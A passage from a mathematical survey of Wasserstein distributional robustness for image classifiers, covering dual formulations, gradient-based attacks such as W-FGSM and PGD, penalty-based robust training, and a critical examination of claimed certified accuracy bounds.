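$$V(\delta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\delta^p + \mathbf{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'} \big(J(x', y) - \lambda \|x' - x\|_r^p\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

Any attack within the budget has an average transport cost of at most $\delta^p$, so for every $\lambda \ge 0$ its expected loss is at most $\lambda\delta^p$ plus the expected value of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Taking the supremum can only increase this bound, so the right side is an upper bound on $V(\delta)$ for every such $\lambda$. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal at the best $\lambda$.

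The supremum treats each image separately. All the interaction between images, which in W-FGSM goes through $\Upsilon$, now goes through the single number $\lambda$.

To recover the sensitivity formula, replace the loss by its tangent. A move of length $m$ in the steepest direction then earns $\|g\|_s m - \lambda m^p$, which is largest at

$$m = \Big(\frac{\|g\|_s}{p\lambda}\Big)^{q-1}, \qquad \text{with value } \frac{1}{q}\,(p\lambda)^{-(q-1)}\,\|g\|_s^q.$$

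Averaging over the data turns $\|g\|_s^q$ into $\Upsilon^q$, and what remains is to minimize $\lambda\delta^p + \frac{1}{q}(p\lambda)^{-(q-1)}\Upsilon^q$ over $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\Upsilon}{p\,\delta^{p-1}}.$$

At this price the two terms are $\delta\Upsilon/p$ and $\delta\Upsilon/q$, which add up to $\delta\Upsilon$. The moves become $m = \delta(\|g\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, exactly those of W-FGSM. Kuhn and colleagues prove the upper half of the first-order formula this way in their survey. (They print $\lambda^*$ with a factor $p$ where $1/p$ belongs, but the slope they arrive at is correct.)

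For the cat and the dog with gradients 1 and 7, $p = 2$ and $\delta = 5$, the Lagrange multiplier is $5/(2 \cdot 5) = 1/2$. Once it is fixed, each animal's net gain can be maximized separately. The cat's net gain, $m - m^2/2$, peaks at $m = 1$, and the dog's, $7m - m^2/2$, peaks at $m = 7$.

The dual is also exact at larger radii, where the linear approximation is not. For the two earlier inputs, whose losses rise by $4m - 2m^2$ and by $m$, with $p = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the optimal dual multiplier is about 0.43 and gives the exact worst-case added loss of 1.54. The multiplier from the linear formula, 1.46, still gives a valid upper bound of 2.12, well below the linear prediction of 2.92.

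The dual gives the correct worst-case loss even for the loss $\max(x - c, 0)$ with all data at 0, where the sensitivity is zero. When the dual multiplier is $1/(4c)$, staying at 0 and moving to $2c$ both have a net gain of zero, so the dual value is $\delta^2/(4c)$, which is the worst-case loss for $\delta \le 2c$. The exact attack splits the mass between these two points because their net gains are equal.

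The supremum is hard to compute. For a neural network, it is another maximization over thousands of pixels, which gradient ascent is not guaranteed to solve. In the last example, gradient ascent started at 0 stays there.

### Training with a fixed price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the dual into a training method by fixing $\lambda$ in advance. Their transport cost is usually a squared norm, so $p = 2$. For each training image, the method runs gradient ascent on $J(x', y) - \lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2$, with 15 steps in their experiments, and then updates the network's parameters using the loss gradient at the altered image. It doesn't require $\Upsilon$, projection onto a Wasserstein ball or a second pass through the data.

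In exchange, $\delta$ becomes a result of training instead of an input. For small moves, a price $\lambda$ makes the attacker spend

$$\delta \approx \frac{\Upsilon}{2\lambda},$$

and $\Upsilon$ changes as the network learns. If training halves every gradient, the attacker's moves halve too, so a network that began by facing a budget of 5 ends up facing one of 2.5. The objective also differs slightly from the robust one. The expected supremum is about $V(0) + \Upsilon^2/(4\lambda)$, so the trainer pays for the square of the sensitivity and not for the sensitivity itself.

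Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they give up a prescribed amount of robustness. They trained networks on MNIST digits with five methods and attacked all five using the same penalties. The average squared distance that the images moved differed by orders of magnitude between the networks. They present this distance as a measure of each network's stability, and it is a good one, but the differences also show that a given penalty does not correspond to a fixed budget.

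To train with a particular $\delta$, one can search for the matching $\lambda$. The dual objective is convex in $\lambda$, so for a fixed network the search is easy if one can solve the inner problem. But the search has to be repeated as the network changes, and sometimes no $\lambda$ works. With the loss $\max(x - c, 0)$, any $\lambda$ above $1/(4c)$ keeps all the data at 0, and any $\lambda$ below it moves all the data further than $2c$, so no single-point attack with a fixed $\lambda$ uses a budget between 0 and $2c$. Bai and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis better suited to gradient-based optimization than duality, and their formula takes $\delta$ directly.

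Fixing $\lambda$ at a high value, however, makes the inner maximization easier to solve. Suppose that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\hbar$ times the Euclidean distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most $\hbar$, while the term $-\lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2$ curves downwards at a rate of $2\lambda$. Once $2\lambda$ exceeds $\hbar$, their sum is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to that peak at a geometric rate. PGD has no comparable guarantee. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general, so they recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). For smooth losses, they also prove that stochastic gradient training approaches a stationary point of the penalized objective at the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate after $T$ steps, up to an error from solving the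 inner problem inexactly.

Solving the inner problem exactly also gives a certificate. Since every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound, the number

$$\lambda\delta^2 + \mathbf{E}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big(J(x', y) - \lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

is at least as large as the loss under any attack of budget $\delta$ on the same images, including attacks that nobody has thought of. It is exact when $\delta$ equals the root mean square of the moves that attain the suprema. W-PGD gives only lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so the two methods complement each other.

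If the ascent misses the maximum of the inner problem, the computed certificate is too small and may not be a valid bound. In the MNIST experiment, with $\lambda$ about 0.37 and ELU units, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Extending the certificate to images outside the data set adds a term that depends on the sample size and the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots.

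The guarantee also covers only small budgets. Combining $2\lambda > \hbar$ with $\delta \approx \Upsilon/(2\lambda)$ gives roughly $\delta < \Upsilon/\hbar$, so a network with small gradients and sharp curvature gets almost no certified radius. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic like any other when $\lambda$ is small, and it did worse than its competitors against large perturbations. But on MNIST it kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits and resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD under an $l_2$ limit. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as for other adversarial methods.

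A related approach replaces the Wasserstein distance with a Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term that favours spreading each image's mass over many destinations. Kuhn and colleagues mention these balls only briefly, but the effect on the inner problem is easy to derive. If the attacker receives a bonus of $\lambda\eta$ times the entropy, the supremum turns into a soft maximum,

$$\lambda\eta \, \log \int \exp\Big(\frac{J(x', y) - \lambda\|x' - x\|_r^p}{\lambda\eta}\Big) dx',$$

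and the best attack draws $x'$ at random with a density proportional to the integrand. For a linear loss and $p = r = 2$, this is a normal distribution centred at $x + g/(2\lambda)$ with variance $\eta/2$ in each pixel. The centre is the W-FGSM move at the same price, and the entropy only adds noise around it. The noise uses up budget: for an image of 3,072 values its mean squared length is $1{,}536\,\eta$, so at $\delta = 1/2$ it would consume everything once $\eta$ reached 0.00016. In their 2025 paper on training, Bai and colleagues name an entropy-based method from 2020, adversarial distributional training, as conceptually close to theirs, and give the use of Wasserstein distances instead of entropy as the key difference.

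### The gradient penalty at a finite radius

The limit theorem leaves open how small $\delta$ has to be. Gao and colleagues treat $\delta\Upsilon$ as a regularization term, a penalty that one adds to the ordinary loss in training, and bound the difference between the penalized loss and the true worst case. They assume that for each data point $x$ there is a number $\hbar(x)$ such that the gradient at $x'$ differs from the gradient at $x$ by at most $\hbar(x)\|x' - x\|_r^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. For $p > 1 + \kappa$, and if pixel values may leave their range,

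$$\big|V(\delta) - V(0) - \delta\Upsilon\big| \le \delta^{1+\kappa}\,\big(\mathbf{E}_P\,\hbar(x)^a\big)^{1/a}, \qquad a = \frac{p}{p - 1 - \kappa}.$$

The proof takes one more application of Hölder's inequality. Moving an image by $m$ changes its loss by the linear amount plus or minus at most $\hbar(x)\,m^{1+\kappa}$, and the budget limits how large the average of these errors can get. (In the 2017 text, the proposition for the upper bound has the smaller exponent $q$ in place of $a$. That bound can fail when $\hbar(x)$ varies strongly between data points. The proof of the main theorem uses $a$.)

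For a smooth loss ($\kappa = 1$), the exponent $a$ determines how much each image's curvature affects the error. At $p = \infty$, $a$ is 1 and the error depends on the average curvature over the data set. As $p$ falls to 2, $a$ goes to infinity and the error comes to depend on the largest curvature of any image, because a distributional attacker can use the whole budget on that image. The guarantee for W-FGSM at $p = 2$ is therefore more fragile than the one for FGSM on the same network.

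In the example with added losses $4m - 2m^2$ and $m$, the largest $\hbar$ is 4. At $\delta = 0.1$, the linear formula predicts an added loss of 0.292, and the true value is 0.273. The error is 0.019, within the bound of 0.04. At $\delta = 1$, the bound is 4, which is useless because it exceeds the predicted added loss of 2.92. In general, the error is small compared with the added loss when $\delta$ is well below $\Upsilon/\hbar$, the same ratio that limits the certificate of Sinha and colleagues. Both depend on how far one can move before the gradient changes by as much as its own size.

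These bounds do not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at kinks. The jumps correspond to $\kappa = 0$, where the bounds allow an error of order $\delta$, as large as the term being corrected.

The survey's version covers every finite $p$ above 1. Assuming a smooth loss and a growth condition, Kuhn and colleagues obtain an upper error of order $\delta^2$ for $p > 2$ and of order $\delta^p$ for $p \le 2$. As $p$ approaches 1, the second rate approaches $\delta$, the same order as the linear term, which is consistent with the formula's failure at $p = 1$.

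At $p = 1$, the linearized dual gives no step length. The net gain $(\|g\|_s - \lambda)m$ is either never positive or unlimited, so the formula cannot determine how to divide a budget. Gao and colleagues still recover the slope when the data set grows as the radius shrinks and the data come from a distribution with a continuous density. The largest gradient norm in the sample then approaches the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the correct slope, because some data point eventually lands near the steepest place. But 10,000 images of 3,072 values each give little assurance that any point is close enough. Computing the Lipschitz constant directly is NP-hard even for some convex losses, as Kuhn and colleagues note.

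At $p = \infty$ the problem is already pointwise and needs no multiplier, and the error bound of Gao and colleagues applies to FGSM without change.

A gradient penalty can make a convex training problem nonconvex, while the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball preserves convexity. Kuhn and colleagues therefore suggest the robust problem as a tractable substitute for the penalized one when a model's loss is convex in its parameters. This is the opposite of the usual conclusion for neural networks. A deep network's loss is already nonconvex, so the penalty remains the simpler option there.

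### FGSM as a curve of steepest ascent

The results so far let the radius go to zero. One can also keep the radius and let the step size go to zero, which is closer to what PGD does. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, study curves $u(t)$ that start at the clean image and satisfy

$$\|u'(t)\|_r \le 1, \qquad \frac{d}{dt} J(u(t), y) \ge \|\nabla_x J(u(t), y)\|_s.$$

The first condition bounds the curve's speed. By the definition of the dual norm, no curve within this bound can raise the loss faster than $\|\nabla_x J\|_s$, and the second condition requires the curve to reach this rate at every moment. Wherever the gradient is nonzero, the curve therefore moves at maximum speed in a steepest ascent direction $h(g)$. FGSM follows the starting direction in a straight line for a time $\delta$. The multi-step version recomputes the direction after each step, which is Euler's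 method.

Weigand and colleagues prove that, for losses with a Lipschitz continuous gradient, iterated FGSM with an $l_\infty$ budget converges to such a curve along a subsequence of step sizes shrinking to zero. Where a gradient component is zero, the steepest direction is not unique, so there can be many such curves.

The proof is more complicated once the attack reaches the edge of the budget. It then requires that taking a signed step and clipping be as good as maximizing the linearized loss over all images within one step of the current image and within $\delta$ of the clean one. This is true for $l_\infty$ because both sets are cubes and each pixel can be treated separately. It can fail for $l_2$ balls, and Weigand and colleagues leave that case open. For other norms, they prove convergence only up to time $\delta$, before the projection can have any effect.

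The theorem justifies small steps, but it gives no convergence rate, so an attacker cannot use it to determine whether 50 steps are enough. It also does not guarantee that the attack finds the worst case, because a curve of steepest ascent stops at the first local maximum it reaches. FGSM with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across that maximum by about one step, since the sign vector always has full length.

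Weigand and colleagues also treat whole data distributions, again with infinite cost for changing a label. When a distribution follows a curve of steepest ascent in the $W_\infty$ distance, almost every image in it follows its own curve of steepest ascent. The images do not interact, as one would expect at $p = \infty$.

With a shared budget, the images affect one another, but when $p = r = 2$ they do so only through a common time scale set by $\Upsilon$. W-PGD is then gradient ascent on the average loss, so with very small steps and no projection, each image follows its own gradient ascent path.

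### The distributional attack of 2018

That flow appears earlier in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018). The paper proposes to find the worst distribution within a given $W_2$ distance of the data by following a Wasserstein gradient flow, which moves probability mass continuously to increase an objective, until the distance reaches its limit. The objective is the expected loss plus $c$ times a Kullback-Leibler divergence. When $c = 0$, the flow is the one just described, except for its time parametrization.

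Stopping this flow at the limit does not generally solve the maximization, although Zheng and colleagues state that it does. For two inputs with added losses $4m - 2m^2$ and $m$, the flow reaches a $W_2$ distance of 1 at moves of 0.98 and 1.02, where the average added loss is 1.51. The maximum is 1.54, at moves of 0.82 and 1.15. The flow moves the first input too far because it follows the current slope and never reverses a move. W-PGD can continue after it reaches the edge of the ball, and its projection then corrects how far each input moves.

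The algorithm that Zheng and colleagues ran differs more from the theory. It processes images in batches of 100 to 200. It adds $c$ times an average over the batch to each image's gradient, giving similar images more weight. One part of this average adds the gradients of those images, and the other pushes the image away from them. The algorithm then takes a step using the sign of the total and clips every pixel to within $\alpha$ of its original value. It is the same as PGD when $c = 0$ or when each batch contains one image.

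The clipping gives every image the same $l_\infty$ allowance, so the threat model is pointwise, although the stated problem has a $W_2$ ball with Euclidean cost. The algorithm also doesn't stay within that ball. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and $\alpha = 0.3$, an image can move a Euclidean distance of $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$, which is 28 times the radius in the stated problem.

Under a pointwise constraint, coordination between images cannot raise the maximum and can only help the search for it. It helped on MNIST, where Zheng and colleagues attacked a robust network that Mądry's group had kept secret for a public challenge. With 50 random restarts, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 89.49% and the coordinated attack reduced it to 88.79%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the figures were 68.54% and 65.70% with ten restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they were nearly equal,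 at 45.09% and 44.98% for a single run. These gains come from adversarial examples that PGD missed within the pointwise limits, so they do not measure the damage a shared budget can do.

The 2018 attack therefore does not contradict the belief of Bai and colleagues in 2023 that nobody had yet carried out attacks under a distributional threat model. The work of Sinha and colleagues comes closer to contradicting it. To check their certificate, they maximized loss minus $\lambda$ times squared distance on test images, for a range of values of $\lambda$, and reported the resulting worst-case losses over $W_2$ balls. Some images could move further than others, and the total movement determined the radius. When they measured misclassification on MNIST, they went back to pointwise PGD. A narrower version of the 2023 claim holds. Compared with both earlier papers, the new element is an attack that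 takes a shared budget $\delta$ as its input and measures the accuracy that remains.

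## How accurate the linear approximation is and what it can certify

A single data point is enough to show how the linear approximation $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$ goes wrong. Let $J(x) = \log(1 + e^{-x})$, the logistic loss as a function of the margin, and put all the data at $x = 1$. The loss falls as $x$ grows, so a pointwise attacker ($p = \infty$) does most damage by moving the point to $1 - \delta$. The exact worst-case loss is therefore $\log(1 + e^{\delta - 1})$. The approximations need only the slope at $x = 1$, which has size 0.269, and the second derivative there, 0.197:

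| $\delta$ | Exact loss | Linear | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.448 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 1.313 | 0.851 | 1.244 |

At $\delta = 0.5$ the loss rises by 0.161, while the linear formula predicts 0.134, about a sixth too little. At $\delta = 2$ the formula misses nearly half of the rise. These errors come from curvature, since the slope of the loss grows in magnitude from 0.27 at $x = 1$ to 0.38 at $x = 0.5$.

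Likewise, for any convex loss, the linear approximation $\delta\Upsilon$ never overestimates the worst-case increase, whatever $p$ and the data set, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. A convex function lies above its tangents, so W-FGSM raises the loss by at least $\delta\Upsilon$, and the true worst case is at least as high. For a concave loss the inequality is reversed, as in the earlier example with two inputs whose losses rise by $4m - 2m^2$ and by $m$, where at $\delta = 1$ and $p = 2$ the formula predicts 2.92 and the true value is 1.54. The loss of a deep network is neither convex nor concave in the image, so the direction of the error can only be found by measurement.

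### The second-order term

In September 2026 Sauldubois proved an exact second-order expansion, where Bartl and colleagues had given only an upper bound. For an expected loss and one-dimensional data it reads

$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\Upsilon + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbf{E}_P\big[J''(X)\,T^2\big] + o(\delta^2),$$

where $\delta T$ is the W-FGSM move.

The first-order move $\delta T$ is enough to compute the second-order term. Suppose the attacker moves by $\delta T + \delta^2 U$. The correction changes the loss by $\delta^2\,\mathbf{E}[gU]$, up to smaller terms. It also changes the budget used by an amount proportional to $\mathbf{E}[gU]$, because $T$ is chosen so that the marginal use of budget is proportional to the marginal gain in loss. If the budget is already used up, $\mathbf{E}[gU]$ must therefore be zero to this order, so the correction does not increase the loss at second order.

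The loss measured on the W-FGSM images also has this expansion, so it matches the worst-case loss up to an error that vanishes faster than $\delta^2$. One extra forward pass through the network, on the altered images, is therefore enough to remove the $\delta^2$ error of the linear formula.

In the two-input example, the second-order value is $2.92\,\delta - 1.88\,\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0.1$ this is 0.273, which matches the exact value to three decimals. At $\delta = 1$ it is 1.03, which is too low, whereas the linear formula was too high, so adding more terms helps only when the budget is small.

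Besides excluding finite data sets, the theorem requires a finite $p$, a twice continuously differentiable loss and a gradient bounded away from zero. It also requires a strong concavity condition, which for an expected loss holds if the loss is strongly concave where the data lie. The logistic loss is convex and fails this condition. As printed, the condition requires a negative value even for an attack that moves nothing, which is impossible, so Sauldubois presumably means attacks of unit size.

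At least for $p = r = 2$, though, the concavity condition and the exclusion of finite data sets seem to belong to the proof and not to the result. The dual form of the problem gives the same expansion for a finite data set if the loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient is Lipschitz and $\Upsilon$ is positive. When the penalty $\lambda$ is large, the best move for each image is close to $g/(2\lambda)$, and its net gain is

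$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{4\lambda} + \frac{g^{\mathsf T}\,(\nabla_x^2 J)\,g}{8\lambda^2}$$

up to smaller terms. Averaging over the images, adding $\lambda\delta^2$ and minimizing over $\lambda$ reproduces both the linear and the quadratic term, with no need for concavity.

The smoothness assumption is harder to drop. The earlier kinked loss $\max(x - c, 0)$, with all data at 0 and $p = 2$, has a worst-case value of $\delta^2/(4c)$ at small budgets. This term is second-order in $\delta$, but the formula omits it because the loss has zero second derivative at 0. The kinks of a ReLU network can cause the same error.

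Sauldubois also ran a numerical example with a smooth functional of two-dimensional data. Beyond a radius of 0.25, the linear approximation differed clearly from the true value, while the second-order approximation stayed close. That threshold depends on the units and curvature of the example, so it doesn't carry over to images. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows that worst-case regret has no linear term when the ordinary minimizer is unique, so the second-order term is the first one that matters in such problems.

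### The fit on trained networks

Bai and colleagues checked the linear formula on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They plotted it against the worst-case loss for two WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the first, they used the cross-entropy loss, $p = r = \infty$ and budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. For the second, they used their own loss, ReDLR (rectified difference of logits ratio), with $p = r = 2$ and budgets from 1/16 to 10/16. ReDLR is 0 for a misclassified image, and for a correctly classified one it is minus the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest, so it lies between −1 and 0.

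The linear approximation is close to the actual loss at small budgets but diverges from it at larger ones. Bai and colleagues find that by 8/255, the budget RobustBench uses for its $l_\infty$ ranking, most networks are outside the linear range and the formula underestimates the loss.

The reference curve is itself a lower bound on $V(\delta)$, because it can only come from an attack. The line is certainly too low wherever it falls below the curve, but it may also be too low where the two agree, since the true worst case may lie above both.

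### From loss to accuracy

Users of a classifier mostly want to know its adversarial accuracy, so Bai and colleagues convert the loss into a lower bound on it. Write $A$ for the accuracy on clean images, $A_\delta$ for the adversarial accuracy at budget $\delta$, and $J_+$ and $J_-$ for the average clean loss on correctly classified and on misclassified images. Then $V(0) = A J_+ + (1 - A) J_-$. Suppose that an attack lowers the accuracy to $A_\delta$ and that the average loss within each group stays the same. The loss after the attack is

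$$A_\delta J_+ + (1 - A_\delta) J_- = V(0) + (A - A_\delta)(J_- - J_+).$$

It cannot exceed $V(\delta)$, and therefore

$$A - A_\delta \le \frac{V(\delta) - V(0)}{J_- - J_+} \approx \frac{\delta\Upsilon}{J_- - J_+}.$$

If a network is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on the images it classifies correctly and 2.2 on the others, an attack that can add at most 0.1 to the loss would lower its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

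In practice Bai and colleagues compute two estimates of $V(\delta)$, the linear value and the loss under W-FGSM, and keep the more pessimistic. The accuracy under W-FGSM itself serves as an upper bound on $A_\delta$. Their tables include the network from the first plot, which has a clean accuracy of 89.48%. Converted from ratios to percentages, the results for $p = r = \infty$ are:

| Budget | Lower bound | Accuracy under strong attack | Accuracy under one step |
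|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| 4/255 | 76.9% | 78.8% | 80.7% |

The strong attack here is 50-step PGD. The interval is narrow, and at these two budgets the lower bound is below the accuracy under PGD for every network in the tables. This is encouraging but does not prove the bound correct, since a better attack might push the accuracy below the bound.

A lower bound above the accuracy under some attack, however, is wrong, and Bai and colleagues report this for some networks at 8/255. The network in the table is an example. Its predicted loss of accuracy under the linear bound is proportional to $\delta$. This loss is at most 12.6 percentage points at 4/255, so it is at most 25.3 at 8/255, and the linear bound there is at least 64.2%. But the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, is 62.8%.

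For the shared budget at $p = 2$, the bounds are much looser. With $r = \infty$ and a budget of only 1/255, the lower bound on the ratio $A_\delta/A$ is 0.02 to 0.20 below the value measured by attack, depending on the network. When the budget doubles, a linear bound should fall twice as far below 1, but for the second plotted network, with $r = 2$, the bound falls 0.059 below 1 at $\delta = 1/32$ and only 0.094 at 1/16. Either the linear formula is already at least a fifth too low at 1/32, and the loss under W-FGSM determines the bound there, or the tables contain something other than the stated formula.

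Bai and colleagues suggest improving the lower bound by estimating $V(\delta)$ with 5 or 50 steps of W-PGD. A stronger attack finds a higher loss, which lowers the bound. The bound is then more trustworthy but less tight, and it is still not guaranteed to hold, because even 50 steps may miss the worst case.

The main advantage of the bounds is speed. On a WideResNet-34-10, computing both takes 0.53 seconds per batch of 100 images, against 456 seconds for AutoAttack. For the full CIFAR-10 test set, that is under a minute instead of almost 13 hours. On the largest architecture, WideResNet-70-16, the times are 1.46 and 2,369 seconds per batch. The gap is partly due to the choice of AutoAttack for comparison, since the bounds are only about 50 times faster than 50-step PGD. They are useful for comparing many networks at small attack budgets before running a real attack on the most important ones.

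### The assumption behind the bound

The derivation assumed that the average loss within each group stays the same. To justify this, Bai and colleagues assume that for every distribution $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball, the distribution of the correctly classified data is within $o(\delta)$ of the original one in Wasserstein distance, and likewise for the misclassified data. They interpret this to mean that the classes are well separated, so a small attack rarely succeeds.

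The assumption fails when no image is near a decision boundary. Suppose every image shifts by $\delta$ in the same direction. The shifted distribution lies in the ball, and no image crosses a boundary. Both groups therefore keep their members, and each moves by exactly $\delta$, not by $o(\delta)$ as the assumption requires.

The assumption also fails for any realistic image classifier, because some share of the correctly classified images can move a little without crossing a boundary. An attacker can shift just those images by $\delta$, which changes the mean of all the correctly classified images in proportion to $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance is at least as large as this change in the mean.

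It also contradicts what the sensitivity $\Upsilon$ measures. If both groups moved only $o(\delta)$, a Lipschitz loss could rise at first order only through images that cross a boundary. But $\Upsilon$ averages the gradients over all the images, and most of them never come near a boundary.

Without the assumption, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss is again $\log(1 + e^{-x})$, with a correct classification when $x > 0$, and that 90% of the data is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 while the other 10% is at $-5$. The average losses are $J_+ = 0.67$ and $J_- = 5.01$. A pointwise attacker with $\delta = 0.05$ can raise the average loss by only 0.027, so according to the bound, accuracy can fall by at most 0.6 percentage points, from 90% to 89.4%. But the same attacker can move half of the correctly classified data across the boundary, which lowers accuracy to 45%.

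This calculation uses the exact worst-case loss, so the linear approximation does not cause the discrepancy. An image that has just crossed the boundary has a loss of about 0.69, far below the 5.01 that the bound attributes to each new error, so the attacker can cause many more errors than the bound implies.

For a finite test set, the asymptotic statement holds trivially because every correctly classified image is a positive distance from the decision boundary. At $p = \infty$, no budget below the smallest of these distances changes the accuracy. For finite $p > 1$, an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a small share of the data, but that share is at most of order $\delta^p$, which vanishes faster than $\delta$. The accuracy therefore does not change to first order in $\delta$, and a bound with an unspecified $o(\delta)$ error holds but gives no information about 4/255 or any other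 particular budget.

### What "certified" can mean

In research on certified robustness, a certificate is a lower bound on accuracy that holds for all attacks within a stated budget. Bai and colleagues announced "certified bounds on adversarial accuracy" in the first version of their paper. In the final conference version they call the bounds "asymptotically certified", which is an improvement, but they still make the same assumption about the two groups. Given the failures at 8/255 and the example above, it is safer to treat the bounds as estimates.

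The relation between loss and accuracy does give valid bounds, if weaker ones, with no assumption about how the data move. Under the cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the network gives the true label a probability of at most one half. No loss is negative, so the share of errors after any attack is at most the average loss divided by $\log 2$:

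$$A_\delta \ge 1 - \frac{V(\delta)}{\log 2}.$$

ReDLR gives an even simpler bound. Its value is 0 on every misclassified image and at least −1 on the others, so $A_\delta \ge -V(\delta)$. The bound of Bai and colleagues with the same loss is $A_\delta \ge -V(\delta) \cdot A/|V(0)|$. The extra factor $A/|V(0)|$ comes from their assumption and makes the bound exact at $\delta = 0$. Without it, one can certify an accuracy of at most $|V(0)|$, which is roughly 0.7 for the second plotted network, although its clean accuracy is 95%.

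A certificate also requires a guaranteed upper bound on $V(\delta)$. Neither the linear value nor the loss under an attack is one. An exact solution of the inner problem in the dual, as in the work of Sinha and colleagues, would do. So would the error bound of $\hbar\delta^2$ that Gao proved for $p = 2$, where $\hbar$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. With the cross-entropy loss, this gives

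$$A_\delta \ge 1 - \frac{V(0) + \delta\Upsilon + \hbar\delta^2}{\log 2}.$$

If the three terms in the numerator are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, at least 75% of the images remain correctly classified under every attack within the budget. The bound uses the sensitivity, but it also requires a network with smooth units and a proven value of $\hbar$. It becomes useless once the numerator reaches 0.69, and networks trained for robustness often have clean losses of about this size.

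### Images outside the data set

A certificate for 10,000 test images does not automatically apply to new ones. Bai and colleagues address this by treating the difference between the sample and the true distribution as one more transport distance. If the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ training images, then every distribution within $\delta$ of the true one lies within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the sample. With a Lipschitz constant $L$, the true worst-case loss then exceeds the one computed from the sample by at most $L\varepsilon$. For images of $n$ pixel values, they state that this holds with probability at least

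$$1 - K\exp(-K N \varepsilon^n).$$

The exponent makes the guarantee useless for images. On CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072 and $N$ is 50,000. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the factor $\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-4619}$, and multiplying by $N$ raises it only to about $10^{-4614}$. Unless the constant in the exponent is extremely large, the exponential is indistinguishable from 1, so the stated probability is about $1 - K$, whatever the network and the data.

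The corresponding rate for the average distance between sample and distribution is $N^{-1/n}$. With 50,000 images it is 0.996, and halving it would take about $10^{925}$ times as many images. Real photographs do not fill the space of all pixel combinations, so the actual distance may shrink faster, but the theorem does not use this fact.

A second problem, which more data would not solve, is that a random sample is almost always infinitely far from the true distribution. Images with different labels are infinitely far apart, so two distributions with different class frequencies are too. If ten classes are equally common, 50,000 random images contain exactly 5,000 of each with a probability of about $2 \cdot 10^{-20}$. CIFAR-10 was balanced deliberately, so its images are not the independent random draws that the theorem assumes. Treating each class separately, with known frequencies, fixes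 this, but the dimension problem remains.

The corollary on adversarial accuracy bounds the drop in accuracy on the true distribution by the drop estimated from the sample plus a sampling-error term, $2L\delta/(J_- - J_+)$. To first order, the estimated drop is $\delta\Upsilon/(J_- - J_+)$. Since $\Upsilon \le L$, the sampling-error term is at least twice the estimated drop, which makes the bound weak.

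Gao avoids the exponent by asking for less. The true distribution need not lie in the ball around the sample as long as the average loss is under control. For one fixed loss and $p = 2$, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{N}}\;\Upsilon + \frac{\hbar\tau t}{N}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, where $\Upsilon$ is the sensitivity under the true distribution. The first term is the linear formula with a radius of $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ however many pixels the images have. A network with small input gradients therefore has a small sampling error too.

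The constant $\tau$ comes from Talagrand's inequality, a condition on the true distribution $P$ that requires $W_2(Q, P)$ to be at most $\sqrt{\tau}$ times the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, for every $Q$. Distributions with a strongly log-concave density satisfy it, but distributions with separate clusters do not. Suppose $P$ has two equal clusters a distance $D$ apart, and $Q$ shifts a share $\eta$ of the mass from one to the other. The Wasserstein distance is then at least $D\sqrt{\eta}$, while the square root of the divergence is only about $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$ for small $\eta$. The ratio of the first to the second grows without bound as $\eta$ shrinks, so no constant $\tau$ is large enough. Photographs of one class could easily cluster in this way.

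For $p = 1$ the condition is weaker, and every distribution on a bounded set satisfies it, but the Lipschitz constant replaces $\Upsilon$. Without more information about the data, the resulting bound is no better than Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities.

Gao's guarantees also concern the expected loss on new unaltered images, and the radius in them shrinks as the data set grows. An attacker's budget stays the same. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, treat this case. They compare the best achievable worst-case loss on the sample with the one on the true distribution, at a fixed budget, for losses between 0 and $\beta$. The two differ by $2D_N + \varepsilon$ or more, in either given direction, with probability at most

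$$\exp\Big(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2 N}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

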